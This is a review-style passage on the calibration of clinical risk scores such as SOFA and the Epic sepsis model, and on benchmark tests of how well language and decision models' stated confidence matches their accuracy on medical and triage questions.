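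Hermsen and colleagues then added age to the score, counting each decade as 2.6 SOFA points. This corrected most of the error across age groups and raised the AUROC in St. Louis to 0.62. (The abstract gives 0.66, which the main text reports for the Chicago hospitals.) An AUROC of 0.62 is still low for deciding who gets a ventilator. Many states had also removed age from their plans after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights, so they might not have been willing to use the better-calibrated score.

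Some of the 31% in the age result may also reflect decisions to stop treatment rather than what full treatment could have achieved. The study reasonably counted transfer to a hospice as a death, but doctors and families are probably more willing to stop treatment for an 85-year-old than for a 35-year-old. SOFA's 2025 revision does not resolve any of this, because it still grades six organ systems and leaves out age.

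### Calibration in Black and White patients

Miller and colleagues studied pre-pandemic records of 95,549 patients at 118 US hospitals. Black and White patients had the same median SOFA score, 4, but in Pennsylvania's top-priority band 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the odds of death in that band were 35% lower for Black patients. Interpreting scores the same way for both groups therefore overstates the risk of Black patients relative to White patients, and some Black patients just outside the top band belonged in it.

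The kidney component probably explains part of this. SOFA grades the kidneys largely by creatinine, a waste product, and Black patients average higher creatinine than White patients with equally good kidney function. At the same kidney score, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than White patients. In *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) tested SOFA and a more detailed laboratory-based score on patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. Both scores overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. In a simulation, 9.4% of all Black patients would have wrongly missed the highest priority. Leaving creatinine out of SOFA reduced the disparity.

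Two studies of patients with COVID-19 also found higher scores among Black patients. In *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, which covered 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven system, Black patients were more likely than White patients to score 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* reported the same pattern in another hospital system, but found no significant difference in hospital deaths.

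The AUROC does little to detect calibration errors. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* compared three scores in two large American databases. In one of them, SOFA's AUROC was between 0.767 and 0.787 for every ethnic group except Asian patients, for whom it was considerably lower. All three scores nevertheless overpredicted deaths, most of all among African American and Hispanic patients. Patients of the same ethnicity with the same SOFA score also died at different rates in the two databases, so a table that correctly converts scores into risks in one set of hospitals could be wrong in another.

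Race and age are hard to separate in Miller and colleagues' data because the Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average. They were also more likely to be receiving full treatment with no limits on care (94.4% against 90.3%), which by itself would lower their death rate. The difference persisted among patients on full treatment, and adjusting for age, other illnesses and diagnosis reduced but did not eliminate it. The table below gives Hermsen and colleagues' results for the St. Louis hospitals, which again count transfers to a hospice as deaths.

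| Group | Observed deaths | Predicted by SOFA | Predicted by SOFA plus age |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Black | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic | 8.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| Other | 15.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Adding age improved the estimate only slightly for Black patients and made it worse for the "other" group. The figures for Hispanic patients come from only 58 people. SOFA's error for Black patients was 1.6 percentage points, much smaller than the errors of 8 and 17 points for the youngest and oldest patients. But an error in the same direction for a whole racial group matters in a scheme where a single point can change a person's rank.

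### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a leading supplier of electronic health records in the United States, provides a model that recalculates each inpatient's risk of sepsis throughout the stay. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis.

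Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The Michigan team found an AUROC of 0.63 and described the calibration as poor. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Of the stays it flagged, 12% involved sepsis.

Sepsis occurred in 12% of the flagged stays and, by subtraction, in about 5.4% of the others. Under the threshold rule from the first section, acting on the alerts is better than ignoring them only for a hospital that would act at a risk below 12%. A hospital that would act at 5% should act on every patient, with or without an alert. The model is useful for thresholds between about 5.4% and 12%, but less useful than these figures suggest if many alerts arrive after a doctor has already noticed the infection.

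In a second Michigan study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues measured how the model's accuracy depended on when its predictions were made. With predictions from the whole hospital stay, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from signs that staff already suspected sepsis. Validation that uses information from after the moment of decision can therefore make an alert seem highly accurate when it is nearly useless in practice.

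Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train the new version on their own records before using it. The Michigan figures for the original model therefore do not apply to the new version, which needs validation at each hospital that trains it.

### The liver Transplant Benefit Score

Since 2018 the United Kingdom has used the Transplant Benefit Score to offer many donor livers to the patient expected to gain most. For each adult on the waiting list, a computer predicts how long the patient would live over the next five years with this liver and how long without a transplant. The score is the difference. A patient with a predicted 1,500 days with the liver and 600 without it scores 900. The patient with the highest score is offered the liver first.

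In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported that the algorithm implausibly predicted longer survival for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. If this error affects the estimate of survival without a transplant, it makes the patient with cancer look less in need of a liver and lowers their score.

Selection may explain the result. Transplant centres accept patients with cancer only if their tumours are small enough, and remove them from the list if the disease advances, so the cancer patients in the records are unusually healthy. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in models of patients with heart disease, where obesity appears to protect against death. Obesity causes heart disease, so patients who developed heart disease without being obese were more likely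 to have another, more dangerous cause. Neither association shows that cancer or obesity prolongs life.

Good average calibration among listed patients would not rule out this kind of fault. A simple test that can reveal it without outcome data is to change one entry in a patient's record and see whether the estimate moves in a medically sensible direction. The score also deliberately counts no more than five years, so a 25-year-old who might gain 40 years can score no higher than a 65-year-old who might gain five.

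### How well researchers validate newer models

Most newer models have had less scrutiny than these three. In a *BMJ* review updated during the pandemic, Laure Wynants and colleagues judged 545 of 606 prognostic models for COVID-19 to be at high risk of bias, meaning faults in their design or analysis could make their performance look better than it was. Common faults included small samples, overfitting and leaving out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. Leaving out these patients directly distorts the estimated risk, because patients with long stays differ from those who recover or die quickly.

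In October 2026, Ashour and El-Banna calculated an AUROC of 0.874 for AI triage, but from only 4 of the 27 studies in their review, and those four varied greatly. Their prediction interval, the range in which a new study's AUROC would probably fall, is 0.80 to 0.92. They also projected that AI triage could prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits while adding 45 to 120 false alarms. If the higher figures go together, that is about three extra false alarms for each case caught, which most emergency departments would accept. But the projection depends on assumed thresholds, which have their intended effect only if the predicted risks are calibrated. The studies' reporting is too patchy to be sure that they are.

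Models often rank patients well in a new hospital but are poorly calibrated there. *AI Predicts Postoperative Mortality in 11 Milliseconds* (Yesil, 2026) describes PRIME-MoE, a neural network that updates a patient's risk of death during surgery. Its developers used 173,990 operations from two databases. When they trained it on one and tested it on the other, the AUROCs were 0.91 and 0.88, but the calibration slopes were between 0.28 and 0.49, far below the ideal of 1. Slopes this low mean that the model's high estimates are too high and its low estimates too low, though Yesil takes them to mean that it drastically overestimates risk. The low estimates may be more dangerous, since staff relying on them could send a patient who needs intensive care to an ordinary ward.

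A Danish model estimates the risk of death from a photograph of the patient's face. *Face-gazing AI outperforms standard means of predicting mortality* (Pearson, 2026) reports that the model was trained on more than 27,000 emergency patients and discriminated better than standard risk scores. *AI Predicts Patient Mortality Using Smartphone Photos with High Accuracy* (MATR, 2026) reports scores, apparently AUROCs, of 0.80 for death within three days and 0.77 within 30 days. Neither account reports calibration, so the published figures support using the model to rank patients but not to tell them their chance of dying. Most of the photographs were taken about six days after admission, long after triage. The researchers plan to test the model on photographs taken on arrival, at several hospitals and with varied skin tones and lighting.

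### Why calibration fails elsewhere, and how to correct it

A score can lose calibration because patients, treatments or records differ from those in the training data. In Hermsen and colleagues' study, 23% of episodes of life support in Chicago ended in death, compared with 14% in St. Louis, although the SOFA scores were similar. A score can also lose calibration over time. In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients enough to cause false alarms.

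Sometimes the cause is only a difference in record-keeping. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, cite a study of prostate biopsies in which family history predicted cancer more strongly in ordinary clinics than in research data. Research staff recorded every affected relative, including distant ones who had a harmless cancer in old age. Doctors in clinics wrote down a family history only when it was remarkable, so the same entry meant something different in the two settings.

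The usual correction works on the log-odds of the stated risk:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

The simplest version keeps b at 1 and chooses a so that the average risk matches the observed rate, which raises or lowers every patient's risk together. If mortality falls from 23% to 14%, a is about −0.61, and a stated risk of 40% becomes about 27%. This is enough when the risks are all too high or all too low by a similar amount on the log-odds scale.

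If the calibration slope is also wrong, the analyst estimates b as well. Suppose b is 0.4, within the range found for PRIME-MoE, and a is −1.77, so that a stated risk of 5% stays the same. A stated risk of 60% then becomes 17%, and one of 0.5% becomes 2%.

Both versions use only the stated risk, so two patients with the same stated risk always receive the same new risk. Neither version can correct an error that depends on something the score leaves out. This is why the errors for young and old patients in St. Louis remained after Hermsen and colleagues corrected the average.

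### The case against automatic recalibration

Many statisticians advise updating a model whenever validation shows poor calibration. Swaminathan and colleagues call this reflexive recalibration when nobody first asks why the calibration failed, and they argue that it can do harm. In their hypothetical example, a model developed at Hospital A to predict cancer recurrence is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. If most hospitals assess tumours as A does, the version recalibrated for B will perform worse at most other hospitals. If B is about to adopt A's method, the original model will soon work better at B too.

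Swaminathan and colleagues question the idea of recalibrating to "local needs", because nobody has settled how local the correction should be. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds and would take years to record enough deaths to recalibrate a model. Knowing the cause of the miscalibration is more useful. If it comes from the way pathologists grade tumours, any hospital can check which method it uses without a new validation study. Changing the intercept for one ethnic group, as some researchers have done with a heart disease model, amounts to adding race as a predictor, and Swaminathan and colleagues object to doing that without a strong causal reason.

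Swaminathan and colleagues' argument is strongest for a model that many hospitals share. A single hospital has a more pressing problem, because it should not keep displaying badly wrong numbers while it looks for the cause. Lee and colleagues' model, for example, overstated the average risk of death twelvefold. The hospital could hide such numbers or apply a provisional correction. Swaminathan and colleagues do not oppose recalibration once someone has looked into the causes, even if that person understands them only partly. Automatic monthly recalibration is more dangerous, because nobody may notice that a new laboratory test or a change in treatment caused the miscalibration. The danger is greatest when the score itself led to the change in treatment.

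### Self-fulfilling predictions

Suppose a score gives each of 100 patients on life support a 95% risk of death, but 20 of them would survive with full treatment. Because of the score, their doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, and all 100 die. The score predicted 95 deaths, so its estimate appears accurate, or even slightly too low.

The 95% could arise without any statistical mistake. Suppose that, in the training data, doctors had withdrawn treatment from 75 of every 100 such patients, all of whom died, and had fully treated the other 25, of whom 20 died. With 95 deaths in 100, the score was perfectly calibrated, and a validation at any hospital with the same habits would have confirmed it. But the risk with full treatment was 80%. After the hospital adopts the score, 5 more patients in every 100 die than under the old practice, and 20 more than if everyone had received full treatment.

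The usual performance measures improve as this happens. For these 100 patients, the Brier score falls from 0.0475 to 0.0025, which looks like a large gain in accuracy. If the hospital also has 100 patients with a correct risk of 10%, the AUROC for all 200 rises from 0.93 to 0.95. Recalibrating the score on the new records would raise the stated risk from 95% towards 100%, making withdrawal look even more justified for the next patient.

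In a formal study of such cases, Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a class of models that harm a group of patients when doctors act on them, yet still discriminate well afterwards. They also prove that a model with perfect calibration both before and after its introduction was useless for decisions, because if the observed death rate at every stated risk is the same as before, using the model has changed nothing. In the example, the five extra deaths show up only as a calibration error of 5 percentage points, which an analyst would probably read as a sign that the score should be more pessimistic.

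A helpful score can also look badly calibrated because the care it prompts prevents deaths. If patients with a stated risk of 40% get extra care and only 20% of them die, the score will appear in validation to overestimate risk by a factor of two. A hospital that judges scores by calibration alone might therefore discard one that saves lives and keep one that leads to more deaths.

### Predicting risk under a named treatment

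A doctor who is considering whether to withdraw treatment needs the risk if treatment continues. Most models give what van Geloven and colleagues call the risk under current care, which mixes patients who received the treatment with patients who did not. For the example, if w is the share of patients from whom doctors withdrew treatment,

risk under current care = w × risk if withdrawn + (1 − w) × risk if treated,

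or 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 80% = 95%. The same 95% could arise if doctors had withdrawn treatment from 90% of the patients and half of the rest had survived. It could also arise if everyone had received full treatment and 95% had died anyway. A family would want to know which of these was the case, but the stated risk is the same in all of them.

Researchers hoped that one algorithm would identify patients with pneumonia who could safely go home. It predicted a low risk of death for those who also had asthma, probably because hospitals had treated such patients intensively. Sending them home because of this prediction would have deprived them of the care that lowered their risk.

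Adding treatment to the model as a predictor doesn't solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues entered a 75-year-old smoker into PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease. Her predicted five-year risk was 15% with blood pressure medication and 11% without it. The medication almost certainly does not raise her risk. People who take it are more likely to have had high blood pressure in the past, which the model does not record. Fitting a model only to untreated patients fails for much the same reason, since doctors usually had grounds for not treating them.

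Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict death on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide whether to start it. Such a model may be accurate for the kinds of patients doctors selected in the past, but its data include no patients whom doctors thought too ill to benefit or well enough to manage without ECMO.

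Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to estimate a separate risk for each treatment option and to state which treatment each estimate assumes, an approach known as prediction under interventions. The developer first specifies the patients, the moment of decision, the outcome and the treatments being compared, then adjusts for the reasons some patients received the treatment and others did not. They suggest adding this specification to the existing reporting checklists for prediction models.

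Randomised trials make this easier because chance decides who is treated, but trials are often small and exclude many of the patients hospitals see. Estimates from ordinary records are valid only if the records include every important reason for treating or not treating. This condition is hard to meet in intensive care, where a doctor may stop treatment because of a patient's appearance or an unrecorded conversation with the family.

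Adjustment also works only if some similar patients received each option. If all hospitals withdraw treatment whenever a score reaches 95%, their records will soon contain no fully treated patients at that level of risk. Even if 20 in 100 such patients would have lived with full treatment, no one could learn this from the records.

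## Benchmark tests of AI models' stated confidence

Hospital risk scores predict what will happen to patients, so researchers can check them against records of who died. Tests of language models and decision models instead mostly check how often a model's answers are right at each level of probability it gives them. Researchers run these tests on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of exam questions or written cases with known answers. A model is overconfident if it gives a set of answers a 90% probability and fewer than 90% of them are right.

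A model could do well on such a test and still give poor estimates of a patient's chance of dying. But the tests show whether a model's stated confidence helps locate its errors, which matters if a hospital wants to act on some answers and have staff check the rest.

### Four ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for one. Any language model can supply this verbalised confidence, but it generates the number like any other text, and nothing in the method ties the number to how often the model is right.

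Researchers can also read the token probabilities behind an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score for every possible next token. If the options carry the letters A to D, the researcher takes the scores s for those four letters at the point where the model writes its answer and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

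p(A) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) + exp(s(C)) + exp(s(D))].

This is the probability that the model writes "A" next, which may differ from the probability that A is right. Some companies also withhold the scores.

Researchers can also estimate confidence without access to the model's scores by asking the same question several times, with randomness in the model's word choice switched on, and counting how often each answer comes up. If four out of five answers are the same, the estimate is 80%. With five runs, the estimate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. Agreement measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets 100%.

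Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer in a single step. The first to become widely known was Jev, which TypeSafe AI trained to give probabilities that match observed frequencies and released in September 2026. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent leaderboards listed more than 100 such models within a month of Jev's release.

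Jev and similar models also return a separate "confidence" value. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven open models with the same interface and found that this value is only the highest probability on a different scale. A screen that displayed both would show the same evidence twice, and users could mistake the two values for independent evidence.

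A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ widely for the same answers. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 500 exam questions with the right option removed. LLaMA-3, a small open model, stated 97% confidence on average, but its token probabilities averaged 28%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess among four options. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) found that the token probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol were higher than its stated ones, averaging 96% against 89%, when it answered difficult diagnostic cases without first reasoning. The token probabilities were also less well calibrated, with an ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.184, against 0.097 for the stated probabilities. Each model therefore has to be tested to find which method works better.

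### Jev and GPT-6 Sol on medical questions

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran Jev and GPT-6 Sol on four medical benchmarks in late September 2026. MetaMedQA contains questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, some of them altered so that none of the ordinary options is right. In PubMedQA, the model answers yes, no or maybe to a question based on the abstract of a research paper. DiagnosisArena contains difficult published cases, and the NEJM cases come from a diagnostic quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Jev returned its own probabilities, while GPT-6 Sol wrote a probability for each option after its default amount of reasoning.

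| Benchmark | Jev: accuracy | Jev: mean probability | Jev: ECE | GPT-6 Sol: accuracy | GPT-6 Sol: mean probability | GPT-6 Sol: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA (1,373 questions) | 74.8% | 0.811 | 0.063 | 82.7% | 0.973 | 0.146 |
| PubMedQA (500) | 78.4% | 0.920 | 0.141 | 78.2% | 0.923 | 0.141 |
| DiagnosisArena (915) | 59.8% | 0.699 | 0.105 | 82.4% | 0.908 | 0.084 |
| NEJM cases (34) | 61.8% | 0.676 | – | 82.4% | 0.944 | – |

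Both models were overconfident on every benchmark. They differed most on MetaMedQA, where GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 93.2% of its answers, including 180 of its 237 errors (75.9%). Jev made 346 errors but gave only 48 of them (13.9%) a probability that high. GPT-6 Sol's answers with probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct only 41.1% of the time, but there were only about 56 of them.

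The altered questions explain much of GPT-6 Sol's overconfidence. The right answer is "None of the above" for 115 questions and "I don't know or cannot answer" for another 162. Judging by the published counts, the model made 178 of its 237 errors on these 277 questions. On the other 1,096 questions it was right 94.6% of the time, much closer to its average stated probability. The altered questions are relevant to hospitals because a patient may have a disease that is not on the list, or a record with too little information for an answer.

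Both models rarely chose "I don't know" when it was the right answer. Jev did so for 17 of the 162 questions (10.5%) and GPT-6 Sol for 14 (8.6%). A hundred of these questions are about an organ that does not exist, yet Jev picked a specific medical answer for 52 of them and GPT-6 Sol for 63. The prompts did not warn that some questions might be unanswerable. In earlier research that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, such a warning raised the rate at which the older GPT-4o correctly chose "I don't know" from 3.7% to between 44% and 52%, so better instructions might help here too. The models had a milder form of the same problem on PubMedQA, where the right answer was "maybe" for 55 abstracts. Jev chose it for 15 of them and GPT-6 Sol for 14.

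Jev lost its advantage on DiagnosisArena, where GPT-6 Sol was right 22.6 percentage points more often. GPT-6 Sol's ECE was also slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Reasoning explained little of the accuracy gap, since GPT-6 Sol still scored 79.2% without it. These figures may not hold for the newer GPT-6.2 models, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026.

### Deferral

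Deferral means passing a case to a human because the model's confidence is below a set level. A hospital could set it up as follows:

1. Run the model on local cases with known answers and sort its answers by confidence.
2. Find the lowest threshold at which the answers above it are as accurate as the hospital requires.
3. For new cases, accept the answers above the threshold and send the rest to staff.
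4. Keep checking a sample of the accepted answers, because otherwise nobody will notice the errors among them.

With a confidence threshold of 0.9 on MetaMedQA, a hospital would accept 726 of Jev's answers, 48 of them wrong, and 1,280 of GPT-6 Sol's, 180 of them wrong. Jev would make fewer errors but leave 647 questions for staff, compared with 93 for GPT-6 Sol. The comparison is fair only if both models answer about the same share of the questions. With thresholds that accepted 52.8% of GPT-6 Sol's answers and 49.7% of Jev's, 94.2% of GPT-6 Sol's accepted answers were right, compared with 93.9% of Jev's.

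Jev's better calibration gave it no advantage because deferral uses only the order of the answers by confidence. If a stated 98% from one model is as reliable as a stated 90% from another, the hospital can set the first model's threshold at 98%. The results then depend on how accurate the model is and how well its confidence ranks its answers. Jev's confidence was somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.845 against 0.801), but GPT-6 Sol started with fewer errors. Calibration matters when someone reads the number as a probability, for example to weigh the harms of treating and not treating.

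Deferring low-confidence answers fails when a model's confidence ranks right and wrong answers poorly. On DiagnosisArena, Jev's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was only 0.645. A confidence threshold of 0.9 accepted 17.3% of its answers, and about three quarters of those were correct. The same threshold accepted 71.1% of GPT-6 Sol's answers, and 91.1% of those were correct.

Deferring uncertain cases to staff can also give them a heavy workload. *Osler* (2026) reports results for the larger model in the Osler family of open medical decision models. On questions about hospital records, when staff took the 20% of cases with the lowest confidence, the model was right on 82.8% of the rest. When staff took half of the cases, this rose to 90.3%. On clinical documents, which were easier, the model reached 98.2% with only 20% deferred.

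Deferral also depends on the human doing better than the model on the cases it defers, which tend to be the hard ones. In the NEJM quiz, an average of 31% of readers voted for the correct diagnosis, well below both models' accuracy. The readers were volunteers of unknown expertise, and a specialist seeing the patient in person would presumably do better. Still, a hospital should test its staff on the deferred cases before relying on them to catch the model's errors.

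### The same model on a new task

A model that is well calibrated on one set of questions may be poorly calibrated on another. Madrid-García and colleagues tested Jev on 172 rheumatology questions from Spanish specialty exams, in Spanish and in English, and on 52 case histories with a list of possible diagnoses. On the English exam questions, its average stated probability and its accuracy were both 91.9%, and its expected calibration error was only 0.010. On the case histories, its average stated probability was 65.9%, but its accuracy was 50.0%. Answers it gave a probability of at least 90% were right 98.5% of the time on the exam and 84.6% of the time on the case histories, though the second figure is based on only 13 answers, 11 of which were right.

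Models can also be underconfident. *Osler*'s developers applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's internal scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. This worked well on several outside tests, with an expected calibration error (ECE) as low as 0.022. But on a new, easier set of questions, the same correction left the models' average confidence at about 80%, while their accuracy was near 90%.

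Averages over many kinds of question can hide such differences. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) found ECEs of 0.022 and 0.026 for two decision models across all extracted items, but some individual items failed. The study recommends using a model only for items it handles well in local tests. An evaluation of Jev on radiology reports, which Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, also advised recalibrating its probabilities for each task.

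Correcting a model's probabilities with local data can make its decisions much more accurate. *TrialJev* (2026) tested how well Jev judged whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. Jev ranked the patient-trial pairs well, with an AUROC of 0.882, but only 63.9% of its decisions were right at the default cut-off. After the researchers adjusted its probabilities using 2,233 pairs from 15 other patients, 81.3% were right.

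The researchers had also accidentally sent 2,638 of the pairs to Jev twice. The second reply gave a different probability, even after rounding, for 1,384 of them (52%), but the decision changed for only 23 of the 2,638 (0.9%). The last digit of Jev's probabilities is therefore partly noise. Delaunay found that asking several questions in one request changed some models' answers, and that yes-or-no questions gave well-calibrated probabilities only if the request defined the boundary between "yes" and "no".

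### Triage benchmarks

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on triage records, which are less tidy than exam questions. The records covered all 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department over about five months. Each model assigned a level of the Emergency Severity Index and stated its confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.099 to 0.355, and most models were overconfident. A model that stated 90% confidence every time and was right 54.5% of the time would have an ECE of 0.355. When the researchers repeated requests, the output varied substantially in 23% of cases.

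The instructions appeared to matter more than the choice of model. Agreement with the nurses ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only a prompt that took the model through the triage procedure step by step produced agreement near 0.75. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven language models with physicians' decisions on 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best two matched the physician's triage level for 61.7% of patients and scored about 0.47 on the same kind of scale.

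Both studies treat the staff's decision as the right answer. That standard is weak, since Sax and colleagues judged nearly a third of visits mistriaged. Later outcomes don't establish the right triage level either. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) explains that a patient with stroke-like symptoms should get an urgent level even if doctors later rule out a stroke and send the patient home. Admission to intensive care also depends on what the hospital's ordinary wards can handle. A triage model's stated 90% confidence is therefore at best an estimate of the chance that a nurse would choose the same level.

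*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 decision models for use in apps that ask people about their symptoms. On 10,000 real cases, the best model chose the same triage level as an existing algorithm 56.1% of the time. The models did better at the narrower task of identifying emergencies. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.87 using a person's demographic details, main complaints, risk factors and answers about warning signs. With an error margin of 5%, it could decide whether a case was an emergency for about half of users. It would defer on the other half, who would go through the full assessment.

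An error here means a disagreement with the algorithm, which may itself be wrong. Ashour and El-Banna found that symptom checkers for patients generally produce more false alarms to miss fewer emergencies, so a model that agrees with one may simply reproduce this tradeoff. Bontrup concludes that decision models could shorten symptom assessments but should not replace triage algorithms.

Some cases have no single right answer. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) had emergency physicians rate how urgently people needed care, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately. Five physicians rated each case, and on 217 cases their agreement was close to chance. The researchers ran 12 language models five times on each of these cases. No model's answers closely matched the spread of the physicians' ratings, and the models' answers were generally less spread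 out. If a model picks the same level all five times, the repetition method gives 100% confidence even though the physicians disagreed.

This probably overstates the difference between models and physicians. The researchers selected the 217 cases because the physicians' ratings were so spread out, and a second panel would probably have agreed somewhat more. Five answers on each side also give only a rough estimate of either spread. In another test, GPT-5.4 saw the physicians' conflicting ratings for 20 of the hardest cases and described what they disagreed about. A physician rated these descriptions 4.75 out of 5 on average but agreed with the model's final choice in only 10 of the 20 cases. In such cases, a written account of the uncertainty may therefore be more useful than the model's choice.

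The format of a model's reply also affects the urgency it conveys. On 527 cases with a clear answer, Claude Opus 4.7 chose too low a level of urgency 7.1% of the time when it had to pick one of four options. In ordinary conversation, it conveyed too little urgency 25.6% of the time, as rated by a second language model. In emergencies, models often began with milder advice, such as contacting a doctor, and only later mentioned the signs that call for an emergency department. A hospital that tests a model on multiple-choice questions could therefore underestimate how often the model's written advice conveys too little urgency.

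### When information is missing

Doctors often have to decide before they have the full picture, so a model's confidence ought to fall when important facts are missing. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested this in two ways on their 500 exam questions. In one, they added notes to the prompt, such as a warning that the case might be ambiguous or incomplete. Confidence barely changed, which they regard as failing to take uncertainty into account. But they had not removed anything from the questions, and accuracy barely changed either. GPT-5, for example, stayed between 82% and 84% accurate and stated about 80% confidence throughout, so it was close to well calibrated.

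The other test, which replaced the right option with "insufficient information", is more revealing. GPT-4o chose the replacement 38.2% of the time, more than any other model, and GPT-5 only 19.2%. But GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, and only 18.6% of its answers were both wrong and above 80% confidence, compared with 82.8% of LLaMA-3's. An 80% confidence threshold would thus have caught most of GPT-5's errors, even though the model seldom declined to answer. All five models are now old, and the test removed only the right option, leaving the clinical details complete.

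*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on cases in which the patient had not yet given all the relevant facts. At each stage, a model saw what the patient had said so far and assigned probabilities to four actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or send the patient to urgent care. The main test had 135 stages from 62 cases. The right action was to ask for more information at 37 of these stages. GPT Sol did best, recognising 10 of them, while Jev recognised 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash none. Jev did much better with urgent cases, identifying 22 of 26.

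The researchers then asked Jev separately whether the information was sufficient. It now flagged 36 of the 37 stages, but also 54 of the 98 at which the patient had already said enough. With a stricter cut-off, chosen using other cases, it flagged 26 of the 37, with 15 false alarms. Much of the useful information was already in Jev's probability, but the default cut-off of 50% was a poor way to use it. A separate question about missing information seems worth including in any triage system if staff tune the cut-off on their own cases.

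Jev's ECE in the main test was 0.226, far worse than the 0.009 of a baseline that gave every patient the same four probabilities, based on how often each action was right in other cases. The Brier score, calculated here by adding the squared errors for all four actions, also depends on how well the probabilities distinguish between patients. Jev scored 0.610 on this measure, better than the baseline's 0.730. Giving all four actions equal probabilities would score 0.750.

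### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds its sets of answers from past cases. To make the sets contain the true answer 90% of the time, the standard procedure is:

1. Collect past cases with known outcomes that the developers did not use to train the model. Suppose there are 99.
2. For each case, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. A high score means that the model thought this outcome unlikely.
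3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position 0.9 × (99 + 1), which is the 90th. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, include every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. For a patient with a 20% probability of death and an 80% probability of survival, the set contains only "survival", while for a patient with a 45% probability of death and a 55% probability of survival, it contains both answers.

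The guarantee follows from the order of the scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. It has a 90% probability of being in the first 90, in which case the set contains the true outcome. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets, which often contain every possible outcome and so give the doctor no information.

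The 90% is an average over all patients and all the samples of 99 cases a hospital might have drawn. With one sample, the long-run rate would typically be between about 83% and 95%. More importantly, the rate can differ between groups of patients, as it did between those who died and those who survived in Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues' study.

Judging by the reported rates, about half of the patients in that study died. If a hospital used the same cut-off for patients of whom only 10% die, and the rates for deaths and survivors stayed the same, the overall rate would be 0.1 × 99.7% + 0.9 × 81.1%, or about 83%, which is below the target. The guarantee no longer applies because the new patients differ from the earlier ones. A new treatment or a model update can also invalidate the guarantee.

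A hospital can calculate a separate q for patients who died and patients who survived, so that the guarantee holds within each group. This requires enough recorded deaths and usually makes some sets larger. The guarantee can still fail if the patients within either group change.

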